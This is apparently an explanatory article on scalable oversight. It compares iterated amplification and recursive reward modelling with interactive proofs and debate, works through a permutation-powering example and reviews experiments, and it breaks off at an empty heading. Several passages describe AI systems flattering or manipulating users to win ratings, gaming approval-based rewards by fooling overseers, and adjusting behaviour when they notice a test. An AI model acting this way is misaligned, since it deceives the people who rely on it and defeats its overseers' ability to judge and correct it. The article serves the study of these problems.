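# Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, compared with interactive proofs as ways to oversee AI

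## The problem of training AI on work people cannot check

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems on work that the overseer cannot judge well unaided. The overseer is the person, with or without AI help, whose judgement supplies the training signal. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, give two definitions of the term. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues used it to mean making effective use of a limited amount of human supervision. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues used it to mean supervising systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. A method of oversight has to cope with both scarce human time and limited human ability.

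Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed two methods in 2018 for overseeing AI systems whose work people cannot check, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. Both are meant to make the overseer a better judge. A different approach draws on interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. In this approach, the overseer stays weak and the AI system has to prove its claims.

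### Where a training signal comes from

A machine-learning model improves by learning from a signal that indicates, for many examples, which of its outputs are better. Whoever trains the model needs a way to produce that signal.

In supervised learning, the trainer supplies inputs paired with correct outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match them. Image classifiers learn this way from pictures that people have labelled. The method is limited when a model learns to imitate human answers, because it can average out random errors in those answers but not systematic ones.

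Reinforcement learning requires only scores, not examples of correct outputs. An agent takes actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each step. Training then changes the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its next action, so that it collects more reward. Because nobody has to demonstrate the right behaviour, the agent can find actions that no person would have chosen. For example, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo once changed the course of a game with a move that no human would have recommended.

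Either kind of learning can draw its signal from several places. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, the paper that introduced iterated amplification to machine learning, distinguish three. The signal is algorithmic if a program can compute it, as when the rules of Go settle who has won. It is human if a person can demonstrate the task or judge the result. The remaining tasks are "beyond human", meaning that nobody can produce either demonstrations or rewards for them, even with human help. Crossing the three sources with the two kinds of learning gives six cases, for which Christiano and colleagues offer these examples:

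| | Algorithmic signal | Human signal | Beyond human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | Learning data structures | Classifying images | Long-term prediction |
| Reinforcement learning | Playing games | Driving "well" | Designing a transit system |

The transit system example shows what is missing in the right-hand column. Suppose a city wants an AI to compare two designs for its public transport. The city could train the AI to imitate human planners' judgements, but those may be far from the best possible. It could instead train the AI on how real transit networks turned out, but each new data point takes ten years to arrive. Christiano and colleagues put economic policy and the security of large computer networks in the same class. A single person cannot take in everything relevant to such a task or judge whether an agent handled it well.

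The line between work people can check and work they cannot is not always sharp, because some work is within human ability to check but takes too much effort to be a practical source of training data. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. A lawyer can judge any one passage, but misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so judging the whole contract reliably requires reading every passage carefully. All that reading produces the label for just one training example.

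### Learning from human feedback

When people can judge an agent's results, the usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score or compare a sample of the agent's behaviour, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. Its predictions then serve as the agent's reward, because reinforcement learning takes far more trials than people could rate.

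*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes reward modelling as separating what the agent should achieve from how it achieves it. The user teaches only the "what", and the learning algorithm works out which earlier actions led to a good result. This lets people train agents for tasks they could not perform themselves, provided that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. For example, few people could work out the joint movements a simulated robot needs to do a backflip, but anyone can see whether the robot landed.

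Leike and colleagues assume that, for many tasks of interest, judging a result is easier than producing it. They name an exception for bare yes-or-no answers, which give the judge nothing to examine, so judging the answer is as hard as answering the question. They argue that judging becomes easier again if the user also demands an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to write. This is true of many explanations, but it is less clear for those that matter most here, because an explanation may contain a flaw too subtle for the judge to find, and training on the judge's approval would then reward it as much as a sound one.

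### What goes wrong with a proxy

When developers cannot get an accurate training signal, they commonly use a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to correlate with what they want. Strong optimisation breaks this correlation, because it held only for the behaviour people had seen before training. Training searches for whatever scores highest, including behaviour that scores well without achieving the goal. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target.

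Christiano and colleagues give the example of an agent trained to maximise reported user satisfaction. Satisfaction may be a fair proxy for long-term benefit to society, which nobody can measure directly, but the agent might keep up false appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Research metrics have the same weakness. Leike and colleagues note that systems produce degenerate results when they directly optimise BLEU, a standard score for machine translation.

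A real case of this kind occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The account does not isolate the effect of the ratings, so it is evidence only that this proxy contributed to the sycophancy.

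OpenAI's checks also failed to stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, which relied partly on the same thumbs-up data. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. It could act that fast because people notice this kind of fault in ordinary conversation, whereas they would not notice it in a transit plan tuned to please its reviewers.

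### Two answers in outline

One answer is to help the overseer judge the work. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by asking copies of the current model easier subquestions, and the model then learns from the combined result. In recursive reward modelling, agents that the user has already trained help the user evaluate the next agent's work. For the transit system, assistants might separately estimate each design's cost and how well it serves different groups of people, and the human would then weigh these estimates. Both methods require that the work, or its evaluation, can be divided into parts that a weaker party can handle.

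The other answer is to make the AI system prove its claim. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes the basic form, in which a powerful but untrusted prover exchanges messages with a weak verifier. The rules should lead the verifier to accept a valid statement and, with high probability, reject an invalid one. In the AI setting, the model is the prover and the human is the verifier. Debate is a variant with two provers on opposite sides.

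*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates the idea with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can respond to the move, the first copy can respond to that, and so on until the game ends and the novice only has to count the score.

Training needs more than a way to check answers. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes the overseer's true preferences as a function that is hard for people to compute and easy for an AI. It separates the problem of teaching a model that function from that of checking that a trained model computes it. According to the paper, research on scalable oversight has mostly dealt with checking and largely ignored teaching. Even if an honest prover has a winning strategy, training may not find it.

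### Finding an answer and checking one

The hope behind interactive proofs comes from computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Its best-known theme is the gap between finding an answer and checking one. One example is the problem of deciding whether a map of towns and roads contains a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every town exactly once. Twenty towns can be arranged in about 61 quadrillion different round trips, too many to try one by one. Checking a proposed trip only requires confirming that each town appears once and that the twenty roads exist. Clay Mathematics Institute's *The Millennium Prize Problems* explains the same gap using a closely related puzzle, without the return to the start.

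Theorists call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.

- **P** contains the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time.
- **NP** contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate, or witness, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The round trip is a witness for the map.
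- **PSPACE** contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

Each class includes the one before it. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, but as of late November 2026 nobody had publicly settled the question (Basu and Sabin, 2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*). If P and NP were equal, a polynomial-time overseer could in principle find any answer it could check.

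Someone who claims that the map has a round trip can present the trip as a witness, but as far as anyone knows, there is no comparably short proof that a map has none. The Go question is harder still, because a winning strategy must contain a reply to every possible sequence of moves by the opponent. To check claims like these, the verifier needs more than a witness to read, and interactive proofs let it ask questions.

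Irving and colleagues use the complexity classes P, NP and PSPACE to compare training methods. They replace the human with a polynomial-time algorithm H that takes a statement and returns true or false. If H answers a question *q* directly, as H(*q*), it can solve the problems in P, which corresponds to supervised learning. If a model proposes an answer *x* and H only judges it, the question is whether any *x* makes H(*q*, *x*) true. This covers the problems in NP and corresponds to reinforcement learning with a human judge. Debate corresponds to PSPACE.

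They present this as an analogy and do not expect practical learning algorithms to solve everything in PSPACE. Lechner and colleagues go further and think that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP. They think its advantage over people will more probably come from facts it has learned about the world. On that view, the complexity results describe what a weak judge could certify but do not establish what a model could learn under such a judge.

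### Human judgement as an oracle

A program can fully check a proposed Hamiltonian cycle because the term has a precise definition. The fairness of a contract clause has no such definition, so a person has to judge it. Theorists represent this human judgement with an oracle, a black box that a computation can query but not inspect. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define an oracle as a function 𝒪 from strings of *l* bits to a single bit. A machine M submits a query *z* and receives 𝒪(*z*) in one step; the pair is written M^𝒪. They take M to represent a set of instructions in ordinary language, and 𝒪 to represent human judgement and any other outside source, such as a search result or a camera. They also consider oracles whose answers vary at random, which is closer to how people judge.

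The definitions of the complexity classes still apply with an oracle. A problem belongs to NP relative to 𝒪 if every "yes" instance has a short witness *w* that a polynomial-time machine can check with the oracle's help. In practice, *w* might be a plan that a model proposes, and people might check it by examining a long argument for it step by step. Polynomially many human judgements can still be far too many to pay for, as the contract shows. The number of queries the verifier sends to the oracle is therefore the natural measure of the cost of oversight, and a good protocol keeps it small.

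Many classical results on interactive proofs rely on having the whole computation written out. Chen and colleagues stress that these results do not carry over directly when part of the computation is a person's opinion, which is treated as a black box.

### Why the problem is still open

Recent evidence suggests that giving people AI assistance does not by itself make them better overseers. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid raters on 3,957 items, including factual claims, possibly deceptive model behaviour and plans for unsafe actions. Some raters worked alone, while others saw up to three candidate answers from a model, each with a short rationale. Another group used a tool that split the question into subtasks and filled in the answers the model was confident about. The researchers took the most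 common answer among three raters as the human verdict.

Overall human accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But on the items that the model itself had got wrong, human accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers, and from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. These are the items for which an overseer is needed, and people caught fewer of the errors when they had assistance.

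Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison of conditions does not establish cause. The subtask tool was also a weak test of dividing up work, because on one dataset it pre-filled 96% of the subtasks, and raters mostly reviewed the model's answers instead of supplying their own. The result is stronger evidence against these two forms of assistance than against assistance in general.

AI already does much of the work that people are supposed to oversee. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production. They argue that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human reviewers long before it becomes too hard for experts to understand. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

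Training still needs a sound signal even if the model is tested afterwards, because a model may behave differently under test. In a lecture in November 2026, Paul Christiano, the first author of the amplification paper, said that current systems can notice a test and already adjust to what they believe the evaluator is looking for, as Gibbs (2026) reports in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*. In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview from the same month (Patel, 2026), he says he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligent system.

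## How iterated amplification works

In iterated amplification, the model learns from answers that the overseer produces with the model's help. These answers are better than any the model could produce alone. Training on them improves the model, which can then help the overseer answer harder questions.

### A person with a weaker assistant

*Capability amplification* (Christiano, 2016) illustrates one round with a question-answering system that cannot answer whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A person has twenty seconds to find out with the system's help. They first ask how to quantify solubility, and the system answers that they can measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. They then ask how much salt and how much sugar will dissolve in a litre, and get 360 grams and 2 kilograms. Using only facts from the system, the person concludes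 that sugar is about six times more soluble, which the system could not work out by itself.

Christiano called this step capability amplification. It turns any given policy into a better one, meaning one that people would be happier with in any situation likely to arise in practice. He proposed it because a precise statement of what people want from a powerful AI system would be extremely complicated, and this procedure would avoid the need for one. The procedure can be slow and wasteful, since it may call the weaker policy many times to produce one answer.

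The 2018 paper turned this idea into a training method. A human expert H trains an agent X, and H can call on several copies of the current X for help. Christiano and colleagues call the combination of H and these copies Amplify^H(X). X then learns from Amplify^H(X) as an ordinary model would learn from H alone. Researchers call this learning step distillation, because it trains a single model to produce directly what the slower collaboration produces.

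The general scheme does not specify what X does, how H uses it or how X learns. In the 2018 version, X answers questions. H asks X one subquestion at a time, reading each answer before choosing the next, and then composes an answer to the original question. Supervised learning trains X to predict that answer.

### Four processes in parallel

Training takes far more answered questions than a person could work through. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a second model, the human predictor H', to imitate what H does. Four processes run at the same time:

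1. Amplify^H(X) answers a question Q drawn at random from a distribution 𝒟. H asks a subquestion Q₁, and X returns an answer A₁ = X(Q₁). This happens *k* times, where *k* is a fixed number, and H then gives a final answer A. The system records the transcript τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
2. H' learns from the transcripts to predict H's decisions, meaning each subquestion and the final answer.
3. Amplify^H'(X), in which H' takes the place of H, answers further questions from 𝒟. The system keeps only the pairs (Q, A).
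4. X learns from these pairs to give the answer A directly when it receives the question Q.

H takes part only in the first process, so the number of transcripts determines how much human time the method needs. H' can learn from relatively few transcripts because it only has to divide questions and combine answers, not solve whole tasks. But H' needs new transcripts throughout training, because H reacts to X's answers, which change as X learns.

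Many real questions come with a long context, such as a question about the largest risks in implementing a hundred-page design. H can often divide such a question without reading the whole document, and can look up small parts of it when necessary. The hope is that the subquestions depend on smaller and smaller parts, until each one concerns an isolated fact. Neither H nor H' sees the whole context. X processes all of it once, then answers many questions about it. This reuse made training about ten times faster in the 2018 experiments.

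### Why X improves from a random start

X begins with random answers, so its subanswers don't help H, and Amplify^H(X) is in effect H alone. H can still answer some easy questions without help, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then rely on X for easy subquestions, which lets H answer slightly harder questions, and X learns to answer those too. Christiano and colleagues describe X as chasing a moving target, because every improvement in X also improves the system that X imitates.

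The method depends on Amplify^H(X) giving better answers than X alone, but the advantage can be small. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one copy, X can still learn from them.

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, studied a similar loop and worked out when such an advantage exists. Three probabilities matter:

- ε is the probability that at least one subanswer is wrong.
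- ξ is the probability that the combined answer would be wrong even if every subanswer were right.
- ρ is the probability that the model gets the whole question wrong when it answers directly.

The combined answer can be wrong only if a subanswer is wrong or the combining step fails, so its error rate is at most ε + ξ. Combined answers are therefore more accurate than the model's own whenever ε + ξ < ρ, but this does not guarantee that retraining on them improves the model. Shin and colleagues guarantee improvement only when 2(ε + ξ), plus allowances for limited data and imperfect optimisation, is below ρ. For example, if the model fails on 60% of the hard questions and the combined answers are wrong at most 25% of the time, the condition holds as long as those allowances total less than 10 percentage points.

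Training never runs the whole tree of subquestions. Each round uses a single step of decomposition, and X learns only from the question and the final answer. Christiano and colleagues use the decomposition to generate training data, then discard it. The finished X may solve the task in a completely different way, for instance with rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. They consider this freedom important because solving an interesting problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it all at once. However, a user of the finished model receives an answer without the subquestions that would help to check it.

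### The thirteenth power of a permutation

A permutation σ rearranges a set of elements, and σ(*x*) is the element to which it sends *x*. The thirteenth power, σ¹³(*x*), is the result of applying σ thirteen times in a row. Christiano and colleagues trained X to compute powers up to the 63rd. H divides each question by one of two rules, depending on whether the power is even or odd:

σ²ᵏ(*x*) = σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*))

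σ²ᵏ⁺¹(*x*) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*)))

X receives the whole permutation as its context, but H does not. H can look up one entry at a time with a primitive question, "What is σ(*x*)?" H immediately gets the correct answer to a primitive question, without the question going to X.

Here is a permutation of eight elements, the size at which training began:

| *x* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
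| σ(*x*) | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

Suppose the question is σ¹³(1). Because 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, H needs some sixth powers to answer it. Because 6 = 2 × 3, sixth powers depend on cubes, and H can work out a cube from σ alone. X therefore has to learn cubes first, then sixth powers, then thirteenth powers.

| Stage | Question | What H asks, and the answers | Who answers | H's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
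| 1 | σ³(1) | σ(1) = 4, σ(4) = 7, σ(7) = 2 | Lookup | 2 |
| 2 | σ⁶(1) | σ³(1) = 2, σ³(2) = 3 | X | 3 |
| 3 | σ¹³(1) | σ⁶(1) = 3, σ⁶(3) = 8 | X | |
| | | σ(8) = 5 | Lookup | 5 |

At stage 1, X still answers at random, but H finds the cube with three lookups and does not need X. X trains on many such answers, for many random permutations, and learns to compute cubes in permutations it has never seen. At stage 2, H asks X for σ³(1) and gets 2, then asks for σ³(2) and gets 3, so σ⁶(1) = 3. X learns sixth powers from answers like this one. At stage 3, H asks X for two sixth powers and adds one lookup. After training on these answers, X can state that σ¹³(1) = 5 without subquestions.

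In practice the stages overlap, because training includes powers of all sizes from the start. Until X has learned sixth powers, most of the training labels for thirteenth powers are wrong. These wrong labels do limited damage, because X trains on each one only about ten times before the system drops it. In the same way, X uses the 8th to 15th powers to learn the 16th to 31st, and then uses those to learn the 32nd to 63rd. Five stages therefore cover every power up to the 63rd, while finding a 63rd power by lookups alone takes 63 lookups.

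### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on this task and four others. A hand-written program played the part of H in all five.

| Task | Question for X | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | What is σᵏ(*x*)? | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables? | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains *x*? | 20,000 |
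| Shortest path | How many steps is it from *x* to *y* in a network of one-way links? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of a function over all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |

They compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning from the correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks and, at worst, needed modestly more training steps. Supervised learning required tens of millions of correct examples, while amplification required between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H. Amplification also took about twice as much computation per question, because Amplify^H'(X) calls both X and H' between 3 and 10 times to produce one answer. A second process generated these answers in parallel, so training took no more time overall.

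The method saves many calls to H partly because H was a short program that H' could learn quickly. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls, since predicting a person might require a high-quality language model. They still expect a decomposition to be easier to learn than a whole task, because dividing a question with X's help is strictly easier than answering it without that help.

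Amplification can work by comparing answers as well as by dividing questions, as in the program for shortest path. To find the first step on the route from *x* to *y*, H asks X for its guess. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of *x*, asks X which candidate is closer to the destination, and returns that one. H doesn't know the right answer, but as long as X's estimates of distance are at all informative, choosing between two candidates gives a better label on average than X's first guess.

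Christiano and colleagues list four simplifications in these experiments:

- A program can divide all the questions, and a program replaced the human. The results therefore do not bear on whether people can divide interesting real tasks, or on whether a model could learn the messy ways in which people would do it.
- Each task has correct answers that a program can compute, which made the experiments cheap to run and easy to score. The method is for tasks without such answers.
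- X learned by imitating the answers of Amplify^H'(X). For many important applications, the researchers expect to derive a reward from the amplified system instead.
- The distribution 𝒟 already covered all the subquestions that H would ask. In a realistic setting, designers would start from the questions they care about and would have to work out which subquestions to add.

### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

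The training loop closely resembles expert iteration, the method behind AlphaZero, in which a model learns to imitate a slow search that uses the model itself. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, explains the parallel with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. AlphaGo Zero learns two functions of the board position: *p* predicts which move the program will eventually choose, and *v* predicts which player will win. To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 steps of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game and uses *p* and *v* to decide where to look. This search is the amplification step. The distillation step then trains *p* to predict the result of the search without running it. A better *p* makes the next search stronger, and *p* then learns from that search.

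Christiano and colleagues relate both methods to dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by storing the solutions to smaller ones in a table and reusing them. In the permutation task, X takes the place of the table.

The main difference is that Go has an external objective, and the search looks for moves that lead to a win. In iterated amplification, a good answer is defined only by how H divides questions and combines the answers. In the transit example, Christiano and colleagues break down the comparison of costs until they reach the question of how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones. Its parts include estimating interest rates, which is a matter of fact, and evaluating "our intrinsic time preferences", which is a value judgement. X is meant to learn about both in the same training.

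Christiano was drawn to this design because nobody has to supply a reward function. In his 2017 post, he argued that using AlphaGo Zero's search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not keep an AI system aligned with what people want. Letting a policy that is already close to aligned think for longer, however, might make it more capable while preserving or even improving its alignment.

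An external objective also has an advantage, which came up in the discussion under the 2017 post. A simulated game of Go has a winner even if both players move at random, so the result always carries some information about the real task. A chain of consultations between copies of X produces no such result. Amplification does have an anchor, because H can answer some easy questions without X. But one participant agreed that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded and more likely to be stable, and said this concern was part of the motivation for the experiments.

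The 2018 results partly address the concern, since training was stable in all five tasks. But in those tasks, every complete chain of subquestions ended in primitive questions that always returned correct facts. In the transit example, some chains would end in a person's judgement, which may be wrong.

### HCH, the limit of amplification

Suppose that X imitated Amplify^H(X) perfectly. X would then answer every question as H would after consulting X. In effect, H could put questions to copies of H, who could put questions to further copies, and so on without end. Christiano named this ideal HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as the fixed point of amplification, meaning that amplifying it again changes nothing.

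Christiano reaches a very similar object in his 2016 post on amplification by building upwards. He starts with an empty policy, ∅, which never does anything. Amplifying it gives ∅⁺, which is H working alone with whatever other tools are available. Amplifying again gives ∅⁺⁺, which is H with access to copies of ∅⁺. Every policy in the sequence is a simple arrangement of copies of H, but the number of copies grows exponentially. If each person asks three subquestions and the tree extends ten levels below the person at the top, it contains 88,573 people. Under some simple assumptions, the sequence converges to a policy that nobody could compute but that has a short description in terms of H.

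HCH lets researchers discuss where training is heading without knowing the details of the model. If the limiting policy cannot do something, no number of rounds of amplification will achieve it. Safety also depends partly on the people in the tree. Hubinger argues that because the tree consists entirely of humans, and developers can control what those humans do, it should be possible to keep the optimisation under human control. Some people in the tree might still follow a harmful policy, by accident or on purpose.

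A real model would only approximate HCH. Hubinger points out that reaching the limit would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. A finite model could therefore behave differently from HCH, and might be unsafe even if HCH were safe.

### Imitating the amplified system or seeking its approval

HCH is the limit only if X learns by imitation, which means learning to give the answer that Amplify^H(X) would have given. X could instead learn from a reward based on the judgement of Amplify^H(X), as Christiano and colleagues expected for many important applications. It would then learn to give whatever answer Amplify^H(X) rates most highly. Hubinger calls these two versions imitative and approval-based amplification.

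The limit of approval-based amplification is generally not HCH, but a tree in which people alternate with models that seek approval. X maximises the approval of H, who consults an earlier model that learned to maximise the approval of H consulting a still earlier one, and so on. Any of these models might find a way to win approval without deserving it, so Hubinger considers it quite difficult to guarantee that such a tree would be safe. Approval-based training directly rewards X for fooling H, whereas under imitation X gains nothing from H's approval.

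The argument for using rewards, as in reward modelling, assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing one. A model trained to win approval might offer ideas or arguments that no human would have thought of, and so outperform HCH. It might also offer bad ideas that sound convincing. Developers would notice if these failed quickly in practice, but if the failures took years to appear, as they might with a transit system, the method would look better than it was.

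Hubinger mentions a way to recover HCH from approval. H could rate X's answer by how closely it matches what H would have done before seeing it. Persuading H would then not raise X's rating, but neither would offering a better idea than H's own.

### Attempts with language models

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a run of the complete loop on a language model, in which a person divides the questions, a predictor H' learns from that person, and X learns from the results. Several projects have run parts of the loop.

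The AI company Deep Cogito uses the name most openly. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, trained from existing Llama and Qwen models by what the company calls "Iterated Distillation and Amplification". Amplification here means using more computation on an answer, with techniques such as reasoning step by step, verifying answers and sampling several responses. Distillation then trains the model to produce the improved results more directly.

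Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the approach to a model with 671 billion parameters. In reasoning mode, the model matched a contemporary version of DeepSeek R1 while using reasoning chains that were 60% shorter. This is evidence that a large language model can absorb some of the benefit of its own slow reasoning, but it does not test amplification as a method of oversight, because the company does not describe a person who divides the questions, and its results are scores on standard benchmarks.

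Other projects keep the decomposition but add an external objective. *LADDER* (2025) describes a language model that writes easier variants of a problem it cannot solve and practises on them by reinforcement learning, with a verification step for its answers. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model breaks questions into subquestions, which a second model uses as hints during training. The second model learns to solve the questions without the hints, much as X learns to answer without H's subquestions. But the training data include the correct answers, which iterated amplification is supposed not to need.

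The study by Shin and colleagues comes closest to the original loop. They used Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters and a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer. For example, to find the year in which the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 died, the model first has to identify King George III and then find the year of his death, 1820. Each model first trained on single-step questions with correct answers. It then went through three rounds, with questions of two, three and four steps. In each round, the model answered the subquestions in order, and its last answer became the label for the whole question. It then trained on these labels to answer whole questions directly.

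All three models improved, while models trained on their own direct answers made little progress. Accuracy on four-step questions rose even during the first two rounds, when training included only two- and three-step questions. In the first round, only 45% of the labels were correct for the smallest model and 65% for the largest. The smallest model improved least.

A second experiment used Bash, a language for giving commands to a computer. A 2-billion-parameter model learned 119 individual commands, then trained on sequences that it had assembled from its own answers. After three rounds, it wrote correct programs for 88% of test sequences of two to six commands when all of those commands had appeared in sequences during training. Accuracy fell to 46% on sequences made up entirely of commands that the model had practised only singly. This supports the 2018 warning that designers must choose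 the distribution of training questions carefully.

The rule for combining answers can also fail. In an arithmetic test with a much smaller model, Shin and colleagues built long additions out of shorter ones by joining the sums end to end. Joining 11 + 22 = 33 to 33 + 44 = 77 correctly gives 1133 + 2244 = 3377. But joining 11 + 22 = 33 to 60 + 45 = 105 gives 33105 as the answer to 1160 + 2245, when the correct sum is 3405. Training on wrong answers like this one undid the model's early gains, and filtering them out restored its progress. The researchers knew in advance where the rule would fail, but a person deciding how to combine judgements about a transit system may not.

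These experiments test whether a language model can learn from its own combined subanswers. They do not test the human part of iterated amplification, because dataset annotators or the researchers had supplied the decompositions. No H made decisions that depended on the model's answers, so there was no H' to imitate those decisions.

Shin and colleagues also trained a model on combined answers before using reinforcement learning. The model had to apply five operations in a row to a string of characters. With reinforcement learning alone, it never produced a correct result, so it never received a reward. After brief training on combined answers, only 77% of which were correct, it succeeded often enough to learn from rewards and improved steadily. Imitating combined answers can therefore prepare a model for reinforcement learning, although in this experiment the reward came from checking results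 against known answers.

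## How recursive reward modelling works

Recursive reward modelling trains each agent by reward instead of imitation, and earlier agents help the user decide what to reward. Leike and colleagues proposed it to extend ordinary reward modelling to results that a person cannot judge alone.

### Learning what the user wants

Leike and colleagues want to create agents that act as their user intends. They consider only one agent and one user, and leave aside whose preferences an agent should follow when people disagree.

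In ordinary reward modelling, the reward model and the agent train at the same time. As the agent improves, it behaves in new ways, and the user's feedback on that behaviour corrects the reward model.

In reward modelling, the user teaches the agent only what to achieve, and the learning algorithm works out how. This leaves the algorithm to solve the credit assignment problem, which is hard. A game of Go, for example, can take more than a hundred moves, and the learner has to work out which of them led to the win. A user who taught by demonstration, or by rating each move, would have to solve this problem first, and the agent could hardly become much better than its teacher.

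Separating the reward model from the agent makes faults easier to find. If an agent behaves badly, developers can check whether the reward model misrepresents what the user wants or whether the agent has failed to maximise a good reward. They can also swap in a more capable agent without teaching the goal again.

### The two assumptions

Leike and colleagues first assume that a model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. They argue that most people learn what others want, and that machine learning has learned other vague concepts, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, given enough labelled examples. They add that a suitable reward function exists whenever good behaviour is possible. One such function rewards the agent only while its history belongs to the set of all histories in which it behaves as it should, so an agent that maximises this reward will behave well.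 As they acknowledge, this does not show that a reward model could learn such a function from a practical amount of feedback.

The early evidence was mixed. Leike and colleagues reproduce results from nine Atari games in which a reward model learned from people's preferences. Its rewards followed the game's real score closely in *Beamrider*, *Hero* and *Q\*bert*, but poorly in *Private Eye*, *Breakout* and *Montezuma's Revenge*. Researchers could measure the mismatch because these games, unlike a novel or a transit plan, have a built-in score.

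The second assumption is that judging is often easier than doing, where "easier" can mean less labour, fewer insights or less computation. The recursion depends on this assumption because each agent has to be easier to train than the one it helps evaluate.

Leike and colleagues concede that yes-or-no questions are an exception to the assumption that evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. They propose also asking the agent for an explanation, but this works for only some answers. An agent can show that a map has a round trip by giving the route, but if it says there is none, its only explanation may be an argument that is as hard to check as the original question.

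Many claims about AI systems resemble the claim that a map has no round trip. An agent can show that a program has a security hole by exploiting it, but showing that the program has no hole means ruling out every possible attack. A user judging such a claim needs someone to search for counterexamples, and a trained assistant could do that.

### The recursion step by step

Leike and colleagues list several reasons why people may be unable to judge an outcome. It may be highly technical, like machine code, or complex, like a corporate network. It may also have delayed effects, like a new gene in an ecosystem. In such cases, the user trains a series of agents:

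1. The user trains a first agent, A₁, by ordinary reward modelling, on a task whose results the user can judge alone.
2. A₁ helps the user judge the results of a second agent, A₂. The user's judgements train a reward model, which in turn trains A₂.
3. The user repeats this step. At each level *k*, the agent Aₖ₋₁ helps the user evaluate Aₖ.

An assistant might, for example, help the user by looking up background information, summarising large amounts of data, interpreting what goes on inside Aₖ, or solving a smaller problem that the user has separated out.

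Aₖ₋₁ learns to help evaluate Aₖ's task, not to do a worse job of the task itself. Helping with evaluation has to be simpler than the task and belong to a narrower domain. If checking a network design required an assistant as capable as the designer, the user would first have to train that assistant and would face the same difficulty again.

The idea is easy to follow if the agents are trained one after another, but Leike and colleagues think it may be better in practice to train them all together, so that each assistant practises on the kind of work it will have to assess. The agents could share parameters or be copies of one model in different roles.

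Leike and colleagues compare recursive reward modelling to a company in which managers evaluate only the people who report to them, with help from other teams. In this analogy, the user teaches employees their jobs, teaches managers how to evaluate, and instructs the chief executive. As the number of levels grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation and leaves more details to agents that have earned trust. They leave open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next.

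### A fantasy novel in two levels

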